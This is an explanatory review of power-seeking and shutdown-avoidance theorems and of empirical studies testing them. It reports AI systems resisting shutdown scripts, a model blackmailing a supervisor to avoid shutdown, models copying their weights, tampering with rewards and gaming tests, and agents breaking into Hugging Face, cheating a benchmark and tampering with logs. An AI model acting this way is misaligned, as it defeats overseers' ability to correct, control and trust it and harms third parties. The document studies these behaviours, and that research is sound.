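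### From staying on to taking over

Even an agent that would certainly avoid shutdown need not harm anyone, and Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting", or proving one claim where the argument needs another. A prediction of catastrophe first needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the strongest of his three claims. Shutdown avoidance becomes relevant only if some system is trying to take over, because it answers people who say we could simply switch such a system off.

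Wanting to keep options open may not be enough to connect the two claims. An agent with that desire might gather as many resources as it can, partly so that people can't use them to restrict it, but it could want to preserve some options without wanting them to be as numerous or secure as possible. Disempowering humanity would also remove some options, such as dealing with other independent agents, a point Thorstad takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow.

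The 2021 theorem links keeping options open with higher POWER, but this doesn't close the gap, because POWER is only the average ability to achieve goals, which an agent can use to save whales as well as to conquer people. In one of the distributions considered earlier, all the reward is on Off. Off then has the highest POWER of any state, so an agent seeks POWER by shutting itself down.

Thorstad contrasts this with three kinds of human disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes. Machines might hold illegitimate power over people, people might lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or people might lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. An agent's POWER can rise when all of these happen or when none do, because the definition of POWER doesn't mention people.

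Thorstad's criticism is decisive against treating the theorem as a proof that machines will take over, but it is less damaging to a more modest use of the result. Switching a system off is the most general remedy for unforeseen faults, and it works only if the system doesn't prevent it. An agent with slightly wrong goals that resists correction may do lasting harm without wanting to rule anyone, so shutdown avoidance would matter even if the conjecture about resources were false. But this argument also depends on the agent's actual goals favouring resistance, and therefore on which goals training produces.

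### What a trained agent optimises

Applying the 2021 theorems to a trained system requires assuming that training on a reward produces something close to an agent that pursues that reward. Turner was already uneasy about this way of thinking in September 2021. In an interview on the research podcast AXRP (2021), he called maximising an objective an unnatural frame for producing the properties we want from a powerful AI, and he cited his own paper in support. A maximiser considers every outcome it could bring about and picks the one that ranks highest under its objective.

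In 2022 he challenged the assumption directly in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, again writing as TurnTrout. He argues that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and he argues that a reward function should not be read as a statement of how good different outcomes are.

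Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is mostly processing trash, cans and arm movements, so training strengthens the computations that deal with them. The robot may later learn that it could also get reward by pressing the button. But training has never strengthened a tendency to pursue button presses, so this knowledge alone gives the robot no reason to press it.

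Turner argues that theorems guaranteeing that certain learning algorithms reach an optimal policy do not rule this out, because their conditions fail in the real world. A robot that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself, and an agent that never tries the button may never learn to seek it. Training that selects for high reward also need not produce an agent that seeks reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim for it. If reward always comes with clean floors during training, selecting for one equally selects for the other.

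In the essay, Turner keeps the informal argument that the theorems were meant to formalise. He explains that a robot that cares about trash would also have a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it might turn the robot into something that no longer cares about trash. He says the same is true of most inner goals, by instrumental convergence. This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, applied to the goals an agent has learned rather than to the reward that trained it.

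This problem affects the 2022 theorem less than the 2021 ones, because a training process could be retargetable even if none of the agents it produced cared about reward. A robot rewarded for collecting trash might come to care about trash, and one rewarded for watering plants might come to care about plants. But someone would have to show that these changes in goals correspond to the theorem's permutations, and learned goals may be much less orderly than a table of rewards.

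How far the essay applies is disputed. Turner later limited it to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, according to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*. The post asks for proofs or experiments to settle the question. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would pursue reward above everything else, but he doubts that any real training process approaches AIXI.

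Turner had argued that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so training can't strengthen thoughts about it. He withdrew this argument in a follow-up because a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems always want reward. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce reward-seeking spontaneously.

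As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports the claim that reward was not Claude's main aim, although the experiment tested only for tampering. An agent might choose its actions for the sake of reward without tampering, and Turner concedes that nobody knows how to test reliably for that motive. He separates reward-seeking from what he calls specification gaming, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Models do this often, so his essay gives no reason to stop worrying about faulty proxies.

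Turner's most complete change of mind about the theorems is in a note he later added to an old forum debate. A critic had argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power and have little in common with intelligence as we know it. At the time, Turner defended optimal policies as a useful simplification. In the note, he says that the critic was right and that failing to listen made his own work far less useful. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems, but about an agent's internal goals, expressed in the concepts it uses to plan, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function.

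Treating the reward functions as an agent's internal goals brings the theorems closer to the arguments of Bostrom and Omohundro, who both wrote about what agents want. It also makes them harder to apply. A designer can write down a reward function and list its permutations, but nobody can yet do this for the internal goals of a large network, or say how likely training is to produce each of them.

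In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (March 2024), Turner says he still worries about people building AI systems into agents and instructing them to carry out large projects, competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, misuse by states, and power and wealth accumulating in opaque automated systems and in their owners' hands. But he had found no good evidence or argument at the time that future language models would endanger humanity on their own initiative, without anyone first directing them at a large-scale task.

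## Shutdown avoidance in trained agents: the theorem and the evidence

The earlier counts include every relabelling of a goal, even those that conflict with how the agent behaved in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) exclude the conflicting goals and prove that, in one kind of new situation, most of the rest still favour staying on. Several groups have since tested language models for shutdown avoidance and related behaviour, but their tests do not closely match the theorem.

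### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of a finite MDP into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. A reward function is training-compatible if, in every visited state, it ranks the trained agent's action highest. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that a reward function can represent this goal, and that training picks that function at random from the training-compatible set. The learned goal may differ from the reward function the designer used.

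Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit the rewards equally well. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose the patrol robot trained in a building with a lab and a yard, and learned to stay in the lab. A goal fits this behaviour if it rewards the lab at least as much as the yard, say 2 for the lab and 0 for the yard. The owner then moves the robot to a new building. From the entrance it can go to the hall and stay there, go to the roof and stay there, or switch off. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards of these three states, so all six ways of assigning rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to them fit its behaviour in training equally well.

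Krakovna and Kramar replace the full orbit with these arrangements, counting only the permuted versions of a goal that remain training-compatible. Swapping the lab's reward with the yard's would take the goal out of the set, but rearranging the three unseen rewards leaves it in.

They also treat shutdown as a state that the agent visits once, so its reward counts once. A robot that stays in the hall collects the hall's reward at every step, so its discounted total is 2 times that reward when γ = ½ and 10 times when γ = 0.9. The table leaves out the one-step delay that all three options share.

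| Hall | Roof | Off | Value of off | Best value of staying on, γ = ½ | Best value of staying on, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

The robot stays on under four of the six goals when γ = ½, and under all six when γ = 0.9.

### The proof

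The proof assumes that all rewards are zero or more. It uses recurrent states, which the agent can keep returning to with certainty. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to such a state if the agent heads there and keeps returning. V grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so it exceeds 1 when the agent is patient enough.

1. Suppose that shutting down is best under some compatible goal. Shutting down earns the off reward once. Heading for a recurrent state earns at least V times that state's reward, since the other rewards along the way can't be negative. The off reward must therefore be the larger of the two.
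2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger one V times by staying on, or the smaller one once by shutting down, so shutting down is no longer best.
3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swapped goal is still compatible.
4. Do the same with each of the n recurrent states for which V exceeds 1. Each swap moves the high reward to a different state, so no two swaps produce the same goal.

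This makes the agent n-fold retargetable away from shutdown. By the counting theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore favour staying on. The robot has two recurrent states, the hall and the roof, so the guaranteed share is two thirds, which equals the share in the table at γ = ½. If training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, the share of goals that favour staying on is also the probability that the trained agent has such a goal.

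The count can fail for a goal that gives zero reward to shutdown and to everything the agent can reach instead, as with the all-zero weights in Montezuma's Revenge. The proof does not cover this exception.

### The assumptions about unseen states

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. They call this a significant distributional shift, which ensures that the recurrent states in the proof are unseen ones. But step 3 also requires that the agent couldn't have reached the unseen states during training, because if it could have and chose not to, that choice is evidence about its goal.

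Suppose a one-way door had led from the lab to the hall. A robot that valued the hall at 3 and the lab at 2 would have gone through it. The trained robot stayed in the lab, so the two arrangements with 3 for the hall are no longer compatible. Of the four that remain, two favour staying on at γ = ½ and two favour shutting down, so there is no longer a majority. The paper treats step 3 as trivial, which is correct only if the agent had no such door or if we judge compatibility without considering the rewards it passed up.

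The result also depends on treating shutdown as a single visit. In the 2021 paper, an agent that is off keeps collecting the off reward at every step. With that convention, the robot would stay on under four of the six goals at any discount rate, and greater patience would not raise the number to six. A single visit is natural if the reward depends on what the robot does, but less natural if the goal concerns the state of the world, because an owner who wants the robot off presumably wants it to stay off.

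The single visit also makes the rule against negative rewards important. Suppose the hall, the roof and being off have rewards of −1, −2 and −3 in some order. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is at most −10 for staying on and at least −3 for shutting down, so the robot switches off under all six goals. Designers often penalise an agent for every step it takes to finish a task, and a goal learned from such a penalty could make shutdown attractive.

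### How training selects a goal

The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely repeats the equal weighting that critics of the earlier theorems rejected. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that it is also not well defined when there are infinitely many reward functions. A weaker assumption is enough for the proof, namely that training is as likely to produce a goal as any of its swapped versions. But this still requires that training not affect how the agent values shutdown relative to the other unseen states.

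Thorstad objects that people and machines learn features that carry over to new cases. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino snake merely because they have never seen one. A trained system may also have learned what theft is, or what a request to stop is, and apply that concept in states it has never visited.

The CoinRun result supports him. If training left the rewards of unseen states to chance, the agent should have headed for an arbitrary spot when the coin was moved. Instead, it reliably ran to the end of the level, as it had in training. Krakovna and Kramar could fairly reply that their theorem predicts only that the agent avoids shutdown, not where it goes, but that prediction also depends on the assumption that the rewards of unseen states are random.

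Learned features don't always make shutdown more likely. If the robot had learned to value being indoors, it would give the hall a reward of 2, like the lab, and at γ = 0.9 it would stay on unless being off was worth more than 20. It would stay on for Omohundro's reason, because it couldn't be in the hall while switched off. If it had learned in training to shut down when asked, it would probably do so in a new building too. Thorstad agrees that too little experience of shutdown requests in training could be a real danger, but the theorem provides no evidence that current training has this gap.

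None of the studies below includes a direct test, which would involve training many agents on the same task from different random starting points, placing them all in a situation unlike their training, and counting how many shut down.

### OLMo-3 during training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model is open, and its developers released copies from successive stages. It first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer some answers over others, and finally to solve problems in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. This last stage is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

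Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 written scenarios, which cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing aligned. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, with 0.5 or above counted as positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored the responses.

| Stage | Positive responses | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
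|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The fall between the first row and the last is probably real. Sixteen scenarios changed label, 13 of them from positive to negative. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model of the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. The height of the peak is much less certain, because at step 200 the judges agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

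The fall could have causes unrelated to goals. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that later training may make the model less likely to express instrumental reasoning without removing the tendency behind it. They also capped responses at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so if later copies reason at greater length, the cap could cut off more of them before they reach a plan. The scenarios also encourage misbehaviour. In one, the model must say how it would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps that people might not notice.

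This study tests whether more reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to seek power, as people often infer from the informal argument. That prediction fails for this model overall, although the early rise fits it. The result doesn't refute the argument itself, because rewards from a program that checks sums give a model little reason to seek resources or survival. The study also doesn't test Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, since it doesn't report a separate rate for shutdown and the models only describe what they would do.

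The result may also depend on the type of training. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding that more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer, made models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. The paper cautions that choosing to stay on in such a test doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

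### Shutdown tests and their critics

In the most direct test, which Thorstad describes in detail, Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve maths problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would trigger a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

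An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced shutdown avoidance to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a rival explanation. Its interpretability team read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same set-up and concluded that the model was mistakenly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, the team also eliminated it in three models by explaining that they should let the shutdown happen by running the command as before.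 It also vanished when the prompt said that the developers would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system, which should have increased resistance in a model that valued its own survival.

This is good evidence against a general drive to survive, but it doesn't refute the informal argument. A model that bypasses a shutdown script to finish its maths problems behaves like Omohundro's chess robot. The effect of a clear instruction supports Thorstad's point about agents with several goals. The test therefore provides evidence about Goal Pursuit on one task, and shows that pursuit can depend on a sentence in the prompt. It doesn't test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because nothing serious was at stake.

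Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in another set of experiments. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this work and notes that some models reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own survival. The scenarios also made harmful action the only way to preserve the goal, so a model may have treated the situation as a puzzle with one solution.

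The same review considers an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in which a model reasoned explicitly about preserving its preferences and, in conditions designed to provoke it, tried to copy its own weights elsewhere. The review rates both studies as weak positive evidence of self-preservation. They test the informal argument in extreme cases, but can't show whether the model acted as a means to a goal or because the scenario suggested that response. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another way to isolate the motive, by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For instance, a model might favour replacing old software except when it is the software being replaced.

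### Making a forbidden shortcut useful or useless

The informal argument concerns usefulness, so a good test should vary how useful the suspect behaviour is. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten models and seven office-like computer tasks, each in eight versions. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and most versions prohibited the shortcut. In two tasks, the shortcut was to disable or evade shutdown controls, in one case to save a training run and in the other to keep a virtual machine usable.

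The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs in the basic version, where the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked that procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task. Telling the models that the task was critical had no effect on the rate.

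Blocking the procedure changes more than the shortcut's usefulness, since a model may try whatever still works. A cleaner comparison leaves the shortcut available in both versions but makes it useless in one. The reported differences imply that models took the shortcut in about 17 of 210 cases when it was useful and in 1 when it was not. In most runs, models avoided the forbidden shortcut even when nothing else would work. In one task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team's budget to cover a shortfall, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

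This study tests the informal argument more directly than the others, and it supports a modest form of Goal Pursuit, in which some models break rules more often when doing so helps. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against users, and they don't regard the behaviour as confirming the instrumental convergence thesis. Each run has one assigned task, and several of the shortcuts are specific to it, so the results don't show that different final goals lead to the same means. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the procedure was blocked. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4.

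### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI initially reported that the agents did this to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

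Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the benchmark's scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages without authorisation, although each was supposed to work in isolation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 joined the attack, and METR reconstructed their motive as understanding how the scorer worked.

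The incident illustrates the informal argument at a larger scale than the laboratory tests. The agents had a narrow aim, but outside access was useful for it, and they sought that access without permission. The incident was not a controlled test, because nobody varied the aim or the usefulness of the access. The 700 agents also can't be counted as independent observations, because they could influence one another through shared messages. The incident only loosely resembles the theorem's conclusion, because the agents were pursuing a score and their reported motive was not to avoid shutdown.

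Their motive is also hard to establish from what they wrote, since, according to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. METR has asked companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced them. Krakovna and Kramar had to assume an answer to the question of how training does this.

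## Power and random goals in decision theory

The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney set training aside and ask what we could predict about a rational agent if we knew nothing about its goals. Both use decision trees rather than MDPs. A decision tree shows the agent's choices and the chance events between them, and every path through it ends in an outcome. The agent gives each outcome a utility and follows the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the strategy's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

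Decision trees allow more goals than rewards on states do, because an outcome can be a whole history. The patrol robot can aim to visit the yard exactly once and then stay in the lab, with a utility of 1 for that history and 0 for every other. Gallow and Tarsney keep the assumption that the agent chooses optimally, but they differ over what it means for a goal to be random and how much an outcome should record.

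### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He grants that Sia has desires and that, without careful design, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. Like Thorstad, he separates the claim that resources would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue them.

Sia's desires assign a number to each possible world, or complete way things could turn out. The draw is random if it meets three conditions:

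- the number has the same average for every world;
- it is as likely to lie a given distance above that average as below it;
- the number for one world carries no information about the number for any other.

Gallow also wants the description of a world to include which action Sia took, so that no world can result from two different actions. He calls worlds described this way "grand worlds". If Sia wants to calculate digits of pi, it may dislike taking a break to seize resources, and Gallow thinks the model should allow for that.

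In any one-off decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer action A to action B as B to A, provided their expected consequences differ. For any set of desires, moving each world's number to the same distance on the other side of the average gives an equally likely set that reverses every preference. The desires that favour A therefore balance those that favour B.

### A bias towards certainty

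With three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be best. The expected utility of a guaranteed outcome is a single random number, while that of a gamble is an average of several. Averages vary less than single numbers, so a gamble is less likely to have the highest expected utility.

Suppose the numbers follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world. The spread of an action's expected utility is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible worlds. The table compares three actions in one decision.

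| Worlds the action might lead to | Relative spread | Chance of being the best action |
|---|---|---|
| One, for certain | 1.00 | 38% |
| Two, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four, equally likely | 0.50 | 29% |

Gallow gives the same three percentages in his own illustration. The certain action also has a 38 per cent chance of being the worst, because its expected utility is more likely to be extreme in either direction.

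This bias can't raise an action's chance of being best above one half, because the best action must beat all its rivals, and an action beats any one rival only half the time. Gallow also proves that this chance is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ when there are n actions, which is a quarter for three and an eighth for four. He warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

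The bias also has no clear connection to the means on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to eliminate them would depend on how they responded.

### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Gallow finds more support for goal preservation. In his example, Sia can keep its desires and later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or it can adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. There are three possible worlds: keep and get *a*, keep and get *b*, or change and get *a*. Sia changes its desires only if it values the third world most. If the values it assigns to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

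Gallow claims only that the probability exceeds one half, and only for decisions like this one. The result depends on the shape of the tree, in which keeping the old desires leaves two worlds open and changing them leaves one. If other people would trust Sia with three further prizes once it had changed, and it could still choose among them, changing would leave more worlds open and the bias would favour it. Gallow thinks the example is typical enough for the bias to appear in many other decisions. In a forum reply, Gallow distinguishes this bias from a desire to survive, because an agent that dies has not changed its desires.

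In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because after the change it no longer has that goal. But Gallow's Sia judges the change beforehand, using the desires it has at the time, and by that standard the change usually looks worse than keeping them. To predict behaviour, we need to know whether real agents plan this way, even if rationality doesn't require it.

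The same reasoning gives Sia a bias towards keeping choices open. Suppose that each day Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and Sia's desires for them are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being the best, so Sia waits on the first day with 90 per cent probability. This bias is much stronger than the bias towards certainty, and it grows with the number of prizes.

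Keeping choices open can mean risking death, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With only two rounds and normally distributed desires, Sia plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time, because playing can lead to a further choice and death is no worse on average than any other world.

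Gallow distinguishes agents that commit to a whole plan in advance from agents that predict their own later choices, and he expects the second kind to play it safe more often in this game. The two kinds can choose differently when, for example, somebody has predicted Sia's choices and rewarded it in advance. But if Sia's desires are fixed and nobody predicts its moves, both kinds choose the same first move, so the 64 per cent figure applies to both.

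Omohundro's chess robot would not play this game, because it can't play chess once it is dead. Nearly every world in which it dies is bad by the standard of its goal. Gallow's random draw rules out any such pattern, since the value of one world can't be used to predict the value of another. Sia may have goals that can be satisfied without Sia.

### Why resources do not follow

Gallow concludes that random desires do not generally bias an agent towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. These sometimes bring more certainty or more choices, but sometimes bring less certainty or fewer choices. For example, the agent might face fewer decisions in a future without people, because other agents force decisions on it.

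Gallow posted an earlier draft as *Instrumental Convergence?*, and a reader objected that his models contain no actions that put an agent in a better position later, such as improving technology or gaining resources. The reader described a long series of decisions in which such steps give the agent more control over the world, and expected most agents with random goals to favour taking them early. Gallow replied that there are two competing biases. One is towards early steps that allow more choices, because more of the possible plans start with them. But those plans may also leave more to chance, and the other bias is against that. He didn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

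The reader then argued that Gallow's fifty-fifty result is the wrong measure because it compares one complete plan with another, when what matters is how many of the best plans begin by improving technology. Any two plans could be equally likely to be the better of the pair even if almost all the best plans began with the same step. To remove both of Gallow's biases, the reader imagined a predictable world in which an upgrade makes each later action ten times as large but does not increase the number of actions. The reader still expected most goals to favour the upgrade, but conceded that this depended a little on the distribution of desires.

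How often a random goal favours gaining power depends a great deal on the distribution the goal is drawn from. For example, a robot on a line can upgrade its motor or leave it alone, and then makes two moves, each to the left or right. With the old motor it moves 1 metre at a time and ends at −2, 0 or 2. With the new one it moves 2 metres at a time and ends at −4, 0 or 4. The robot should upgrade if it wants to be as far right or as far left as possible, but not if it wants to be at 2. If each final position has an independent random value from the same distribution, upgrading is equally likely to be better or worse.

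The bias towards resources is therefore absent partly because Gallow's model treats every world as unrelated to every other. Ordinary goals value similar outcomes similarly, and many of them favour more of something over less. A realistic distribution over goals would include such patterns, and some of them would favour resources. Gallow's result shows that rationality alone doesn't create the bias, but the goals that people or training would produce may still have it.

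### Tarsney's three grades of convergence

Tarsney assumes less about how the goals are distributed. He fixes a finite set of at least three outcomes, with utilities between 0 and 1, and allows any distribution of utility functions that meets three conditions:

- **Symmetric:** moving the same utilities to different outcomes leaves the probability unchanged.
- **Regular:** every region of possible utility functions with a volume above zero has a probability above zero.
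- **Non-uniform:** the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, because an agent that doesn't care what happens has no goals.

The symmetry condition serves the same purpose as the permutations that Turner and colleagues used for MDPs. Tarsney does not require utilities to be independent, or high utilities to be as common as low ones.

A random agent, in his sense, has a utility function drawn from such a distribution and picks at random when options tie. It chooses between two situations, each with its own further choices and chance events. A ranking of situations is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three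 conditions.

### Four meanings of more power

Tarsney measures power by what an agent can bring about. Each strategy available in a situation produces a lottery, which is a list of probabilities for the outcomes. A situation gives the agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and "wider" can mean four things.

| Relation | What the more powerful situation offers | Grade of convergence |
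|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each in any direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each in any direction | Strict |

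In a simple example of *inclusion*, an agent can either get outcome x for certain or have a choice between x and y. The choice is never worse, and it is better whenever y has the higher utility. If exact ties between utilities have probability zero, half of random agents prefer the choice and the rest are indifferent. If the indifferent agents split evenly, 75 per cent choose it. In general, if a situation offers an extra lottery, some utility function assigns that lottery a higher expected utility than anything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar functions. Regularity gives these functions a positive probability, so more than half of random agents choose the larger set.

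*Interiority* removes the indifferent agents. Suppose one situation gives x, y and z a probability of 1/3 each. A second situation lets the agent give any one outcome a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. An agent with any preference among the outcomes can do better by favouring the best one, so it will choose the second situation. The general proof uses the same reasoning. If the agent can adjust the probabilities in every direction, it can always move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

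These two relations rarely apply to real choices, because most actions rule out an option that another action keeps available. *Permuted inclusion* is more flexible because it allows outcomes to be relabelled before the sets are compared. For example, a choice between y and z gives more power than getting x for certain, even though x is no longer available, because relabelling x as y turns the certain outcome into one of the options in the other set. By symmetry, a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set or its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse.

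However, the extra lotteries may help only agents who would have chosen the larger set anyway. In Tarsney's example, z always has a probability of 1/6. Going up gives x a probability of 1/2 and y a probability of 1/3. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries. The first gives x a probability of 1/3 and y 1/2, and the second gives x 1/6 and y 2/3. Agents who prefer x to y go up and those who prefer y to x go down, so the chance of going down is still one half. The second lottery only shifts probability from x to y, so it doesn't attract agents who prefer x.

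*Permuted interiority* restores a strict majority for the larger set. Some agents slightly prefer the smaller set to its relabelled copy. The larger set offers something a little better than the copy, so some of these agents switch to it. Agents who prefer the copy were already choosing the larger set, so more than half of all agents now choose it.

For example, one situation gives x a probability of 80 per cent and y and z 10 per cent each. The other guarantees y at least 70 per cent and lets the agent divide the remaining 30 per cent as it likes. Swapping x and y in the first lottery gives a lottery that is also available in the second situation, where the agent can also raise or lower each probability. An agent whose utilities for the three outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 chooses the second situation about 57 per cent of the time. An agent that values only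 x chooses the first, so the convergence is not absolute.

### Why no complete ranking works

Each of these relations leaves some pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose, and three outcomes are enough to show it.

Option A lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving each of the other two with a probability of 1/2. Option B lets it give a chosen outcome a probability of 3/5, leaving each of the other two with 1/5. The table shows the best expected utility that each of two agents can get from each option.

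| Utilities of x, y, z | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent in the top row wants only to avoid one bad outcome, which option A lets it rule out. The agent in the bottom row values only one outcome, so it prefers option B, which gives it the best chance of getting that outcome.

Two populations of agents can both meet all three of Tarsney's conditions and still make opposite choices. In the first, 99 per cent have the utilities 0, 1 and 1, with every order equally common. In the second, 99 per cent have 1, 0 and 0, again with every order equally common. The remaining 1 per cent of each population have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1. About 99.7 per cent of the first population choose A, while about 99.3 per cent of the second choose B.

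A complete ranking must rank A above B, rank B above A, or treat them as equal. If it ranks one option higher, nearly everyone in one of the populations chooses the other. If it treats them as equal, one of the populations still chooses A or B far more often than the other. So no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent. Tarsney gives a similar pair of options for any larger number of outcomes.

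The proof applies to any measure of power, even a sensible one. Tarsney considers a measure that averages, over all sets of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give each set. Option A scores 0.69 on this measure and option B scores 0.65, so the measure gives the wrong prediction for the population that is hard to please.

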